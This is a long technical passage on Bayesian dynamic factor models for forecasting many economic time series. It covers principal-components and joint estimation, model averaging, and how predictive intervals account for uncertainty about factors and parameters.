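# Bayesian Dynamic Factor Models for Forecasting Many Time Series, and How Their Predictive Uncertainty Is Estimated

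## What a dynamic factor model is

A dynamic factor model (DFM) is a statistical model of many time series at once, such as a country's output, employment, prices and interest rates. Every series depends on a few shared, unobserved series called factors, and on a component specific to that series. The factors follow an autoregression, meaning a regression on their own past, so a forecaster can project them forward and use them to forecast every series. Central banks, financial institutions and statistical offices use these models widely (Barigozzi and Hallin, *Dynamic Factor Models*, 2023).

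The older tool for the same job is the vector autoregression (VAR), which regresses each of several series on past values of all of them. It works well for five or six series and badly for a hundred. With 100 series and four lags, each equation has 400 lag coefficients and a constant, which makes 40,100 coefficients in total, plus 5,050 variances and covariances of the errors. Sixty years of quarterly data supply only 240 observations of each series, too few for least squares to determine the 401 coefficients in each equation. Even with a single lag and no constants, Barigozzi and Hallin count 15,050 parameters for 100 series.

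Leaving series out can also make forecasts worse. In *Implications of Dynamic Factor Models for VAR Analysis*, Stock and Watson (2005) recall that the Minneapolis Fed's first real-time VAR, which had six variables, forecast inflation so poorly that Robert Litterman added an exchange rate, a stock index and a commodity price index. They also note that the Federal Reserve's economists follow hundreds, if not thousands, of variables before each policy meeting, presumably because they find them useful. A DFM can use all those series without estimating a coefficient for every pair.

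### The equations

Let y(t) be the list of N observed series at date t, after the modeller has subtracted each one's mean. Let f(t) be the list of r factors, with r much smaller than N. The model is

```
y(t)  = Λ f(t) + v(t)
f(t)  = Φ₁ f(t−1) + … + Φₚ f(t−p) + η(t)
vᵢ(t) = ρᵢ₁ vᵢ(t−1) + … + ρᵢₖ vᵢ(t−k) + εᵢ(t),    i = 1, …, N
```

The matrix Λ has one row per series and one column per factor. Its entries, the loadings, measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The product Λ f(t) is the common component, and v(t) is the idiosyncratic component, the part of each series that the factors do not explain. The matrices Φ₁ to Φₚ are the coefficients of a small VAR with p lags for the factors, and the numbers ρᵢ₁ to ρᵢₖ are the coefficients of a separate autoregression for the idiosyncratic component of series i.

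The model has two kinds of shock. A factor shock η(t), such as a credit crunch, moves every series with a non-zero loading, and its effect lasts because the factors depend on their past values. An idiosyncratic shock εᵢ(t), such as a strike in one industry or a mistake in one survey, moves only series i. Researchers usually assume that all these shocks are normally distributed, independent over time and independent of one another. The covariance matrix Σ of η(t) and the variance σᵢ² of each εᵢ(t) are also unknown.

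The factor structure greatly reduces the number of parameters. With 100 series, two factors that follow a two-lag VAR, and one lag for each idiosyncratic component, the model has 200 loadings, 8 factor coefficients, 3 distinct entries in Σ, 100 idiosyncratic coefficients and 100 idiosyncratic variances, for a total of 411. The number of free parameters is slightly smaller because the modeller has to fix the scale and sign of the factors by convention. Without a fixed scale, doubling a factor and halving all its loadings would leave its contribution to each series unchanged.

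Correlation between series arises only through the factors. With one factor, the covariance between series i and series j is λᵢλⱼ times the variance of the factor. Suppose three series and the factor all have variance one, and the loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The three correlations must be 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. A hundred series have 4,950 distinct correlations, and a one-factor model determines all of them from 100 loadings. This is a severe restriction that the data could easily violate.

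The same structure produces the forecasts. Suppose a series has a loading of 0.9 on a factor that keeps 0.8 of its value from one quarter to the next, and its idiosyncratic component keeps 0.3. If the factor is now 2 and the idiosyncratic component is −1, the forecast for next quarter is 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.3, or 1.14. The forecast for four quarters ahead is 0.73, nearly all of it from the factor, because the idiosyncratic component has shrunk almost to zero. The other 99 series help only by improving the estimate of the factor's current value. Stock and Watson (2016), in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, prove the general result that, given the factors and a series' own past, the other series add nothing to the forecast of that series.

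That result requires the idiosyncratic components to be uncorrelated with one another, the assumption that defines the exact DFM. Stock and Watson consider it unrealistic in many applications, since two series from the same survey may share measurement errors, and two series from the same sector may share movements that no economy-wide factor captures. The approximate factor model, which Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild introduced in 1983, allows a limited amount of such correlation, so some other series can still help a little with the forecast.

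A single factor can account for much of the variation in an economy's broad aggregates. In the 2016 study, Stock and Watson estimated one factor from 58 quarterly series on US real activity, then regressed four aggregates on it that they had not used to estimate it. The factor accounted for 73 percent of the variation in four-quarter GDP growth and 92 percent for employment, with industrial production and sales in between. These figures measure fit within the sample after slow trends are removed, and a good in-sample fit does not guarantee good forecasts.

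### Stacking the lags

Series do not all respond to the business cycle at the same speed. Factories may cut output in the quarter when demand falls and cut jobs in the next one. The modeller can allow for this by letting a series depend on last quarter's factor as well as this quarter's:

```
yᵢ(t) = λᵢ₀ f(t) + λᵢ₁ f(t−1) + vᵢ(t)
```

A change of notation removes the lag. If we stack the two values of the factor into a vector F(t) = (f(t), f(t−1))′ and the two loadings into a row Λᵢ = (λᵢ₀, λᵢ₁), the equation becomes yᵢ(t) = Λᵢ F(t) + vᵢ(t). Economists call this the static form, although F(t) still moves over time, and call the entries of F(t) static factors to distinguish them from the underlying dynamic factors. In general, q dynamic factors that enter with s lags become q(1 + s) static factors. The static form is convenient because we can estimate the factors with simpler methods, especially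 principal components.

Stacking also puts the model into state-space form: one equation for the observed data and one for the evolution of unobserved states. For a single factor whose own autoregression has two lags, the two equations are

```
yᵢ(t) = [ λᵢ₀  λᵢ₁ ] [ f(t)   ] + vᵢ(t)
                     [ f(t−1) ]

[ f(t)   ]   [ φ₁  φ₂ ] [ f(t−1) ]   [ 1 ]
[ f(t−1) ] = [ 1   0  ] [ f(t−2) ] + [ 0 ] η(t)
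```

The top row of the state equation is the factor's autoregression. The bottom row only restates that f(t−1) equals f(t−1), so it has no shock. Written this way, the state depends on the past only through its value one date earlier, and the Kalman filter, a recursive algorithm, relies on this. At each date the filter predicts the state from the previous one, uses that to predict the data, and then corrects the state in proportion to the prediction error. For given parameters, it produces an estimate of the factor at every date and, from the prediction errors, the probability of the whole data set.

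The idiosyncratic components need some care, because their autocorrelation would otherwise sit outside the state equation. Doz and Fuleky (2019), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, describe two remedies. The modeller can add the components to the state, which makes it long: in the one-factor example with 100 series and one idiosyncratic lag each, the state grows from 2 elements to 102. Alternatively the modeller can filter the data first. If series i loads only on the current factor, with loading λᵢ, subtracting ρᵢ yᵢ(t−1) from both sides gives

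```
yᵢ(t) − ρᵢ yᵢ(t−1) = λᵢ f(t) − ρᵢ λᵢ f(t−1) + εᵢ(t)
```

The error is now pure noise and the state still has two elements, however many series there are.

### Factor-augmented VARs

A factor-augmented VAR (FAVAR) is a VAR that combines some observed series with estimated factors. Ben Bernanke, Jean Boivin and Piotr Eliasz named it in 2005. A typical version puts three factors and the central bank's interest rate into one VAR, so that the interest rate responds to the factors and the factors respond to past interest rates. With four lags, this VAR has 68 coefficients, including constants. Each of the other series loads on the factors and the interest rate in its own equation.

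A DFM is a VAR of this sort with many coefficients fixed at zero, as Stock and Watson showed in 2005 by substituting the factor equation into the equation for the data. These zeros mean that past values of individual series do not enter the equations for the factors, and past values of one series do not enter the equation for another. Stock and Watson tested these restrictions on 132 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003 and rejected many of them, but nearly all the coefficients that violated the restrictions were too small to matter economically. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the restrictions in a forecasting model.

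### Parameters, factors and forecasts as probabilities

A DFM with 411 parameters is still a large model for 240 quarters, and the factors are unknown as well. Koop and Korobilis (2010), in *Bayesian Multivariate Time Series Methods for Empirical Macroeconomics*, warn of over-parameterization in VARs and FAVARs alike, and the remedy they survey is Bayesian estimation. Write θ for all the loadings, autoregressive coefficients and variances, f for the whole history of the factors, and Y for the data. The Bayesian begins with a prior, p(θ), a probability distribution for the parameters that does not depend on the data. It might put most of its weight on moderate loadings and on factors that do not explode. The likelihood is the probability of the data for given parameters. Multiplying the two gives, up to a constant, the posterior, which is the distribution of the unknowns given the data. Because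 the factors are unknown too, they appear in it beside the parameters:

```
p(θ, f | Y)  ∝  p(Y | f, θ) · p(f | θ) · p(θ)
```

No formula gives this distribution, so researchers sample from it by simulation, usually with an algorithm called the Gibbs sampler. Each simulated set of parameters and factor values is called a posterior draw. Summaries of several thousand draws approximate the same summaries of the posterior. For example, the average of a loading across the draws approximates its posterior mean.

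For a forecaster the posterior is an intermediate product. The object of interest is the predictive density, the probability distribution of future observations given the data, averaged over the posterior. If T is the last date in the data and h the number of periods ahead, it is

```
p(y(T+h) | Y) = ∫ p(y(T+h) | f, θ, Y) · p(θ, f | Y) dθ df
```

A predictive interval is a range that should contain the future observation with a stated probability, say 90 percent. It is easily confused with an interval for a parameter, but the two can differ greatly in width. In *Bayesian Leading Indicators*, Otrok and Whiteman (1996) fitted a one-factor model to four monthly series on Iowa's economy, measuring each as the monthly change in its year-over-year growth rate. The loading for employment had a posterior mean of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.038, so it lies between about 0.03 and 0.19 with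 roughly 95 percent probability. With enough data, that interval would shrink toward a point. An interval for next month's employment figure would not, because next month's shocks have not happened yet. The estimated idiosyncratic variance for employment implies a typical shock of about 0.3 percentage points. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly would need a 95 percent interval of at least 0.6 points on either side, and shocks to the factor widen it further.

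The third band in that paper shows two standard errors around the posterior mean of the factor. It measures only the error from using a finite number of simulated draws, and it is so narrow that it merges with the line for the mean. The posterior distribution of the factor is far wider, so the band does not show the precision of the model.

### Origins

Factor models began in psychology, where Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability lay behind people's correlated scores on different mental tests. His model did not involve time. John Geweke's doctoral thesis under Christopher Sims, published as *The dynamic factor analysis of economic timeseries models* (1977), let the factors be autocorrelated and let series respond to them with a lag. *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024), a survey, calls the lagged loadings extremely innovative but notes that Geweke kept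 the strict assumption of unrelated idiosyncratic components, which suits only small sets of series. Also in 1977, Sargent and Sims found in *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory* that two factors could explain 80 percent or more of the variance of major US variables, with one factor moving mainly with real activity and the other with prices. Robert Engle and Mark Watson moved estimation to the state-space form in 1981. Stock and Watson (1989), in *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, used that form to estimate "the state of the economy" as a factor behind four monthly series: industrial production, personal income, sales and hours worked. Their index closely tracked the one that the US Department of Commerce was already publishing. Most models of the period were about this small because maximum likelihood became impractical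 as the number of parameters grew. An exception was *A Dynamic Index Model for Large Cross Sections* (Quah and Sargent, 1992), which explained employment in sixty US sectors with two factors.

Bayesian work on these models began with forecasting. Litterman (1982), in *A Use of Index Models in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, used a prior to impose an index structure on a forecasting model with adjustable strength, and tested the result out of sample, though these indexes were observable rather than latent. Otrok and Whiteman (1998), in *Bayesian Leading Indicators*, the published version of the Iowa paper, treated the factor as missing data and simulated it along with the parameters. Given the factor, each series follows an ordinary regression with autocorrelated errors, and Siddhartha Chib and Edward Greenberg had already shown how to sample the parameters of such a regression. Otrok and Whiteman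 derived the distribution of the factor given the parameters. Stock and Watson had computed their index at a single estimate of the parameters, whereas the Iowa index came with a distribution that allowed for uncertainty about them. In the working paper, a test on 100 artificial observations of four series took 320 minutes on a 90 MHz Pentium for some 10,000 draws. Otrok and Whiteman judged that it recovered the parameters quite well, which seems generous, because for one series the true idiosyncratic variance was 3 and the posterior had a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The simulated factor did follow the true one closely, which mattered more for an index of economic conditions.

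## Estimating the factors first: principal components and model averaging

In the 1990s, the simulation that Otrok and Whiteman used for four series was impractical for two hundred. Forecasters with that much data estimated the factors first, with a method that takes seconds, and then used the estimates in an ordinary regression as if they were observed data. The alternative is to estimate the factors, loadings and dynamics jointly. Computers are now fast enough for either approach, so the choice depends on the data and the purpose of the forecast.

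### The two-step method

The standard version comes from Stock and Watson's *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002). They first took logarithms of most series that were not already rates or percentages, differenced most of them to remove trends, and then standardised every series to mean zero and variance one. Without standardising, the factors would mostly track whichever series fluctuated most, whether or not the rest of the economy moved with it. They also treated any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing, because they thought such values were usually coding errors or one-off events such as strikes.

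The first step proper estimates the factors by principal components. Write xᵢ(t) for the standardised series and F(t) for the static factors. The method chooses the factors and the loadings together so as to minimise the squared distance between the data and the common components:

```
minimise over Λ and F:   Σᵢ Σₜ ( xᵢ(t) − Λᵢ F(t) )²
```

The solution can be computed directly. The estimated loadings are the eigenvectors of the series' covariance matrix with the r largest eigenvalues, and each estimated factor is a weighted average of the N series at date t, with the loadings as weights. If some values are missing, the forecaster fills them in with the model's fitted values, recomputes the components, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

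Averaging many series can recover a factor because the idiosyncratic components largely cancel. If there is one factor with standard deviation one, the loadings average 0.5, and the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated with standard deviation one, then the plain average of 100 series is half the factor plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Doubling that average recovers the factor with a typical error of 0.2. With four series the typical error is 1, as large as the factor's standard deviation. Weakly correlated idiosyncratic components still largely cancel, so the method also suits the approximate factor model.

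The second step is a regression of the future value directly on today's factors:

```
yʰ(t+h) = a + b′F̂(t) + c₁ y(t) + … + cₚ y(t−p+1) + e(t+h)
```

For output, yʰ(t+h) is the average growth rate over the next h months and y(t) is the latest month's growth. For prices, yʰ(t+h) is average inflation over the next h months minus the latest month's inflation, and y(t) is the latest change in inflation. If it is January 1970 and h is 12, the last row of the regression pairs the factors of January 1969 with growth from then until January 1970. The forecaster then applies the fitted coefficients to the factors of January 1970.

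Another way to forecast, which follows from a DFM's equations, is to fit a VAR to the factors and iterate it forward h times. Stock and Watson avoided this because a VAR has many more coefficients to estimate. The direct method also does not compound errors in the factor VAR over 12 or 24 steps. However, it needs a separate regression for every target and horizon, so it gives no joint distribution for several series or for a whole path. Its forecast errors also overlap, since growth over the year from January and growth over the year from February share eleven months, and standard errors have to allow for this.

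### The 2002 experiment

Stock and Watson used 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998 to forecast industrial production, personal income, sales, employment and four price indexes. Each month from January 1970, they repeated the outlier screen, re-standardised the data, and re-estimated the factors, the number of lags and the coefficients, using only data up to that month. They forecast 6, 12 and 24 months ahead and compared the results with an autoregression, a three-variable VAR, a regression on well-known leading indicators and, for inflation, a Phillips curve, which forecasts inflation from unemployment. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the autoregression, so a figure below 1 is an improvement on it.

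| | Output, 6 months | 12 | 24 | CPI inflation, 6 months | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading indicators | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Three-variable VAR | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Phillips curve | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Factors only | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.57 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| Factors and own lags | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
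| One factor and own lags | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Two factors and own lags | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

In the "factors only" and "factors and own lags" rows, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) set the number of factors each month by rewarding fit and penalising extra coefficients. Output here means industrial production.

For output a year ahead, forecasts from the factors alone have nearly half the squared error of an autoregression. Their typical error was about 3.5 percentage points of growth, compared with 4.9 for the autoregression. One factor does not help forecast output, but two provide most of the gain. This is probably because the first component loads mainly on output and employment, while the second loads on interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, which better predict the coming year. Inflation forecasts need inflation's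 own recent values, and adding a single factor to them works as well as any alternative.

These gains are less certain than the table suggests. The standard error on the 0.52 is 0.26, so the improvement is a little under two standard errors. Employment gained much less, with a ratio of 0.92 at 12 months. The one-factor row is the best for inflation at 6 and 12 months, but nobody in 1970 could have known to choose it. The data were also the revised figures available in 1999, which are cleaner than what forecasters had at the time. On the other hand, Stock and Watson point out that the leading indicators were chosen because they had forecast well over the same decades, which makes that benchmark look better than it should. In their 2016 survey they concede that the early hope of a breakthrough in forecasting was misplaced, mainly because the shocks that matter most, such as Iraq's invasion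 of Kuwait in 1990, are unknown in advance. They still credit factor models with meaningful improvements for real activity.

### Averaging over many regressions

A component's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the predictors it explains, and doesn't depend on the target. Keeping the first few components therefore doesn't guarantee keeping the ones that explain the target. For this reason, Koop and Potter (2003), in *Forecasting in Large Macroeconomic Panels Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, allowed any subset of the components to enter the regression and averaged over the subsets.

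K candidate components give 2ᴷ subsets, each of them a model M. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by the probability of the model given the data:

```
p(M | data) ∝ p(M) · p(data | M)
E[ y(T+h) | data ] = Σ p(M | data) · E[ y(T+h) | data, M ]
```

Here p(M) is the model's prior probability, and p(data | M), the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior for its coefficients. There are often too many models to evaluate them all. Thirty components give more than a billion models, which would take about twelve days at a millisecond each. Koop and Potter put it at almost two years, which looks like a mistake. They had more than a hundred components, far too many to evaluate every model, so they sampled models in proportion to their posterior probability.

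The sampling is fast because principal components are orthogonal, that is, uncorrelated with one another. In a regression with correlated predictors, the case for one predictor depends on which others are present: hours worked may help to forecast output if employment is absent and add nothing if it is there. A sampler then has to reconsider the predictors one at a time, and it wanders slowly from model to model. With orthogonal regressors and a given error variance σ², each component can be judged alone. Koop and Potter gave its coefficient a normal prior centred on zero, with a variance 1/g times the sampling variance of its least-squares estimate. The odds that component j belongs in the model then work out as

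```
odds(j) = θⱼ / (1 − θⱼ) · √( g / (1 + g) ) · exp( tⱼ² / (2(1 + g)) )
```

where θⱼ is the prior probability of inclusion and tⱼ is the component's t-statistic at that value of σ². To draw a whole model, the sampler makes K independent random choices with these odds. It then draws σ² given the model and starts again. The square-root term is a penalty for complexity. With θⱼ at one half and g at 1/160, about one over the number of quarters, a component needs a t-statistic of about 2.3 for even odds.

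Averaging also changes the width of the forecast distribution. Koop and Potter average the second moment, E[y²], across models in the same way as the mean, and then subtract the square of the averaged mean. If model M has forecast m with variance V, and m̄ is the averaged forecast, the result is

```
variance = Σ p(M | data) · V  +  Σ p(M | data) · (m − m̄)²
```

The second sum measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two equally probable models forecast growth of 1 and 3 percent, each with a variance of 4. Their second moments are 5 and 13, which average 9. Subtracting 4, the square of the mean forecast, gives a combined variance of 5, whereas a forecaster who chose either model alone would have reported 4.

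The application used 162 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2001 to forecast GDP growth and the change in CPI inflation from 1970 to 2000, one, four and eight quarters ahead. The table gives root mean squared errors as percentages of those from a two-lag autoregression, for g equal to one over the sample size.

| | GDP, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
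| First few components, in order | 94.9 | 99.4 | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| Most probable subset | 96.5 | 101.5 | 93.5 | 102.4 |
| Average over subsets | 94.1 | 100.1 | 91.2 | 100.8 |
| Average, with no component ruled out | 171.1 | 188.2 | 120.6 | 141.7 |

The second and third rows exclude in advance the tiny components beyond those that hold 99.9 percent of the variation in the predictors. With these excluded, the factors cut errors by 5 to 9 percent one quarter ahead but do not reduce them a year ahead. Averaging beats choosing the most probable subset by a little over 2 points and the conventional choice by about 1. These gains are smaller than the gain from the factors themselves, but Koop and Potter reasonably call them appreciable, given how little there is to gain. The published article, *Forecasting in dynamic factor models using Bayesian model averaging* (Koop and Potter, 2004), reaches the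 same conclusions.

These results are much less encouraging than Stock and Watson's from 2002, partly because the targets differ. Stock and Watson forecast average growth over the whole horizon, including the next few months, where the factors help. Koop and Potter forecast growth only in the last quarter of the horizon.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a bad prior. When every component had an even chance of entering, the models included dozens of them. Over the full sample, a regression of GDP growth on the first 10 components has an R² of 0.23, and on the first 100 it has 0.78, although the hundredth eigenvalue is a ten-millionth of the first. The forecasts were very poor. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the forecast should contain about 95 percent of outcomes, but they contained only 58 percent of GDP outcomes one quarter ahead. The single most probable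 model's intervals contained 39 percent, so averaging helped but didn't make up for the bad prior. With the tiny components excluded, these figures were 96 and 95 percent.

Koop and Potter offer two explanations for the small gains. One is that the target's own lags already contain most of the useful information. The other is that the regression coefficients change over time, which at longer horizons outweighs the small contribution of the factors. The first explanation fits the table well. The second is plausible, but overfitting would also produce excellent fit followed by poor forecasts, so this pattern alone is not enough to confirm it. Later work lets the model weights change over time, and prediction pools extend averaging to models from different families.

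### What an interval from the second step leaves out

The interval that ordinary regression software gives for the second-step forecast allows for future shocks and for uncertainty about the coefficients. It takes the regressors as known, but F̂(T) is an estimate. With different idiosyncratic components at date T, the same true factor would have produced a different estimate and so a different forecast.

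Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, worked out the missing term. Their 95 percent interval for the future value is

```
ŷ ± 1.96 √( σ̂² + A/T + B/N )

A = ẑ′ Avar(δ̂) ẑ       (uncertainty about the coefficients)
B = α̂′ Avar(F̂) α̂       (uncertainty about the factors at date T)
```

The vector ẑ holds the estimated factors and other regressors at date T, δ̂ holds all the regression coefficients, and α̂ holds the coefficients on the factors. Avar is the large-sample variance before division by T or N. The forecaster estimates Avar(F̂) from the loadings and the residuals the factors leave in each series. Regression software already includes σ̂² and A/T. The new term, B/N, shrinks only as the number of series grows, however long the history.

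In the earlier example with 100 series, the factor's error had a standard deviation of 0.2. If the coefficient on the factor is 1 and the regression error also has a standard deviation of 1, B/N is 0.04, and accounting for the factor's error widens the interval by 2 percent. With four series, B/N is 1 and the interval widens by 41 percent. For a large panel, treating factors as data does little harm to an interval for a future observation, because next year's shocks account for most of its width.

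The conditional mean is the forecast that someone who knew the true factors and coefficients would make. An interval for it leaves out σ̂², so errors in estimating the remaining variance affect its coverage more than they affect the coverage of an interval for the future value. Bai and Ng simulated 50 series over 200 periods with correlated idiosyncratic components. When the calculation ignored that correlation, intervals for the conditional mean had a coverage of only 73 percent, while those for the future value had the correct 95 percent. This problem matters more for a central bank that reports expected inflation with a band around it than for one that reports a range for actual inflation.

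The formula requires a panel large enough that √T is small relative to N. Otherwise, the estimated factors bias the regression coefficients. For 240 quarters √T is about 15, so 100 series are enough, but 10 are too few. The interval for a future value also assumes normally distributed regression errors. If the forecaster also uses estimated idiosyncratic components as predictors, the standard errors need a further adjustment even when N is large, as Fosten (2017) shows in *Confidence intervals in regressions with estimated factors and idiosyncratic components*.

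A bootstrap relaxes some of these assumptions by replacing the formula with simulation. Gonçalves, Perron and Djogbenou (2016), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models*, build an artificial panel from the estimated common components plus resampled idiosyncratic residuals, and re-estimate the factors from it. They build an artificial target in the same way, rerun the regression, and divide the new forecast's error by its standard error. After many repetitions, the quantiles of these scaled errors replace the 1.96. The method doesn't require normal errors, so the interval can be lopsided if the residuals are, and it also corrects the bias that arises when N is modest. For changes in US inflation, the bootstrap's 95 percent interval lay entirely below zero after the 2008 financial crisis, when many people feared deflation, whereas the Bai and Ng interval included some positive values.

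For forecasts more than one period ahead, the errors overlap, and the resampling has to preserve that overlap. Djogbenou, Gonçalves and Perron justify two ways of doing this in *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation*. *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* (2025) extends the theory for the regression coefficients to factors that have only a weak effect on the panel, so that averaging across series gives less information about them.

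None of these corrections accounts for uncertainty about the number of factors. Model averaging accounts for uncertainty about which components to include, but it treats the components themselves as data. This is internally consistent in Koop and Potter's regressions, where the components are the predictors and there are no true factors behind them. But if a forecaster believes the components are estimates of true factors, model averaging omits the B/N term, which reflects the error in estimating those factors.

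### Joint estimation compared

Forecasts that use all the posterior draws from a joint model account for uncertainty about both the factors and the coefficients without a separate formula. However, the joint model requires assumptions about how all its parts behave.

Bernanke, Boivin and Eliasz (2005), in *Measuring the Effects of Monetary Policy*, estimated the same FAVAR in two steps and jointly, using 120 monthly US series from 1959 to 2001. Their two-step method extracted principal components, removed the part that came directly from the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and fitted a VAR to the resulting factors and that rate. Their joint method assumed normal, mutually independent idiosyncratic errors and used 10,000 iterations of a Gibbs sampler, discarding the first 2,000. They traced the effect of a surprise rise in the interest rate on twenty variables. The point estimates were broadly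 similar, but the joint method estimated the responses of prices and money very imprecisely, and increasing the number of factors from three to five did not help.

The principal components could fully reproduce the jointly estimated factors, but not the other way round, and they had more short-run variation. Bernanke and colleagues report only in a footnote, without figures, that the principal components forecast inflation, industrial production and unemployment moderately better, especially at longer horizons. They suspect that the joint model lost information because of its extra structure.

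This is weak evidence for the two-step method. The footnote covers the predictive power of the factors but not predictive intervals, where the joint method should have its advantage. The priors were deliberately diffuse, so the joint model had little of the shrinkage that makes Bayesian forecasts of large systems work. Its factors were smoother, as expected, because principal components average across series at one date, while a state-space model also uses neighbouring dates. Some of the short-run variation that the state-space model removes is bound to be noise.

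Which approach the general arguments favour depends on the data. Stock and Watson's 2016 survey lists efficient treatment of missing observations, smoothing over time, and Bayesian inference as advantages of the state-space approach. Its drawbacks are the number of parameters and the need to specify the dynamics of every component. If that specification is wrong, the posterior intervals will not reflect the error. Principal components need far fewer assumptions.

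A forecaster with a hundred or more series, few gaps and one or two targets should probably start with the two-step method and the Bai and Ng interval or a bootstrap. The method is quick enough to rerun at every forecast origin, and the error in the estimated factors is small with that many series. Joint estimation is better with ten or twenty series, because the averaging in the first step then leaves a large error in the factors. It is also better when the panel has many gaps, or when the user needs one coherent distribution for many series and horizons.

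Catherine Doz, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin developed a compromise. They use principal components to get first estimates of the factors and parameters, then run the Kalman filter with those parameters to re-estimate the factors. This recovers the smoothing over time and handles gaps in the data, with almost no extra computation. The result is still a plug-in forecast, however, meaning a distribution computed as if the estimated parameters were the true ones.

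## Choosing the data, the number of factors, the restrictions and the priors

Before joint estimation can start, the forecaster has to decide which series to include and in what form, how many factors and lags to allow, how to identify the factors, and which priors to use. *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2012) sets out these decisions for a small DFM of the US economy with 12 quarterly series from 1951 onwards, which makes it a good worked example.

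### Preparing the data

The usual DFM describes series that fluctuate around a constant mean, so the forecaster first has to remove trends. Amisano and Geweke use growth rates for consumption, investment, GDP, wages, money, stock prices and the GDP deflator. They leave hours worked, unemployment, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and two interest rate spreads in levels. A remaining trend is easy to spot in the estimates because one factor follows it with an autoregression close to a random walk, and unrelated series load heavily on that factor because they trend too.

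The right transformation is less clear for some series. Chan and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Dynamic Factor Models for High-Dimensional Matrix-Valued Time Series*, difference all ten of their indicators for 19 OECD countries, including unemployment. A model of the unemployment rate in levels forecasts a return to its historical average, with intervals that eventually stop widening, whereas a model of its changes has no average level to return to and its intervals widen without limit. The two models' forecasts differ little over a quarter or two.

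*Adaptive adequacy testing of high-dimensional factor-augmented regression model* (2025) reports that many series in FRED-MD, the monthly database of the St. Louis Fed, remain nonstationary after the standard transformations because of breaks around 2008. Breaks in the loadings can also make the number of factors look larger than it is. If every series changes its loading on a single factor in 2008, a model with constant loadings needs two factors to fit the data, one that equals the true factor before 2008 and zero afterwards, and one that is zero before 2008 and equals the true factor afterwards. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) shows that, in general, a model with r factors and m such breaks appears to have (m + 1)r factors. It also dates five breaks in FRED-MD, in January 1969, January 1983, June 2008, March 2010 and February 2020.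 A forecaster can start the sample after a break, which leaves fewer observations, or let the parameters change over time.

The next step is to standardise the series. In a test on past data, the means and standard deviations must come only from observations up to the forecast origin, as in Stock and Watson's 2002 experiment. The mean matters more than the standard deviation, because long-horizon forecasts from a stationary model return to it. If growth averaged 0.8 percent a quarter up to the origin and 0.6 percent over the full sample, a forecaster who subtracts 0.6 builds the later slowdown into every long forecast. This makes the model look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Using the full-sample standard deviation does less harm, since the model re-estimates the variances.

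To return to the original units, the forecaster multiplies each simulated future value by the series' standard deviation and adds its mean. If the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, a simulated value of −0.5 becomes growth of 0.5 percent. To forecast the level of GDP, the forecaster starts from the last observed log level, adds the log growth along each simulated path, and takes the exponential. Adding up the endpoints of the quarterly growth intervals would give the wrong interval for the level, because it ignores how the errors in different quarters are correlated.

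This conversion treats the sample mean as exact. For a series with a quarterly autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, the mean of 60 quarters has a standard error of about 0.39 standard deviations of the series. Including this error would widen a long-horizon interval by about 7 percent. Amisano and Geweke account for it by estimating intercepts jointly with the model's other parameters.

Forecasters also have to decide how to treat extreme values. *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series* (2025) finds that truncating them improved one-month-ahead forecasts for many FRED-MD series. Truncation suits point forecasts better than intervals, because a model fitted to truncated data will underestimate the chance of large shocks.

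### How many factors and lags

The most common guide to the number of factors is a family of information criteria that Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed in 2002. One of them picks the number k that minimises

```
IC(k) = ln V(k) + k · (N + T)/(N·T) · ln( min(N, T) )
```

where V(k) is the average squared residual after removing k principal components. With 120 series and 240 dates the penalty is 0.06 per factor, so an extra factor has to remove about 6 percent of the remaining variance to be worth including.

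Estimates of the number of factors in FRED-MD vary. Michael McCracken and Serena Ng found eight, and *Tail-robust estimation* gets seven from all three criteria it tries. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that the criteria choose too many when the user allows up to 20. It also tries parallel analysis and a version based on ranks, which give six or seven factors, depending on the period. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it explains more than it would in scrambled data. In practice, researchers often choose the number for convenience. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) uses seven factors because more would improve the fit only a little and add a lot of computation. *MACROCAST* (2026), which simulates training data from a DFM, allows at most three, and drops to two or one when the estimation fails to converge.

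None of these criteria depends on the forecast target, and they compare models only by the number of factors. The marginal likelihood, which Koop and Potter used to weight their regressions, can also compare lag lengths and error structures. For a DFM it requires an integral over all the parameters and factors. Fuentes-Albero and Melosi (2011), in *Methods for Computing Marginal Data Densities from the Gibbs Output*, start from an identity that holds at any parameter value θ*:

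```
p(Y) = p(Y | θ*) · p(θ*) / p(θ* | Y)

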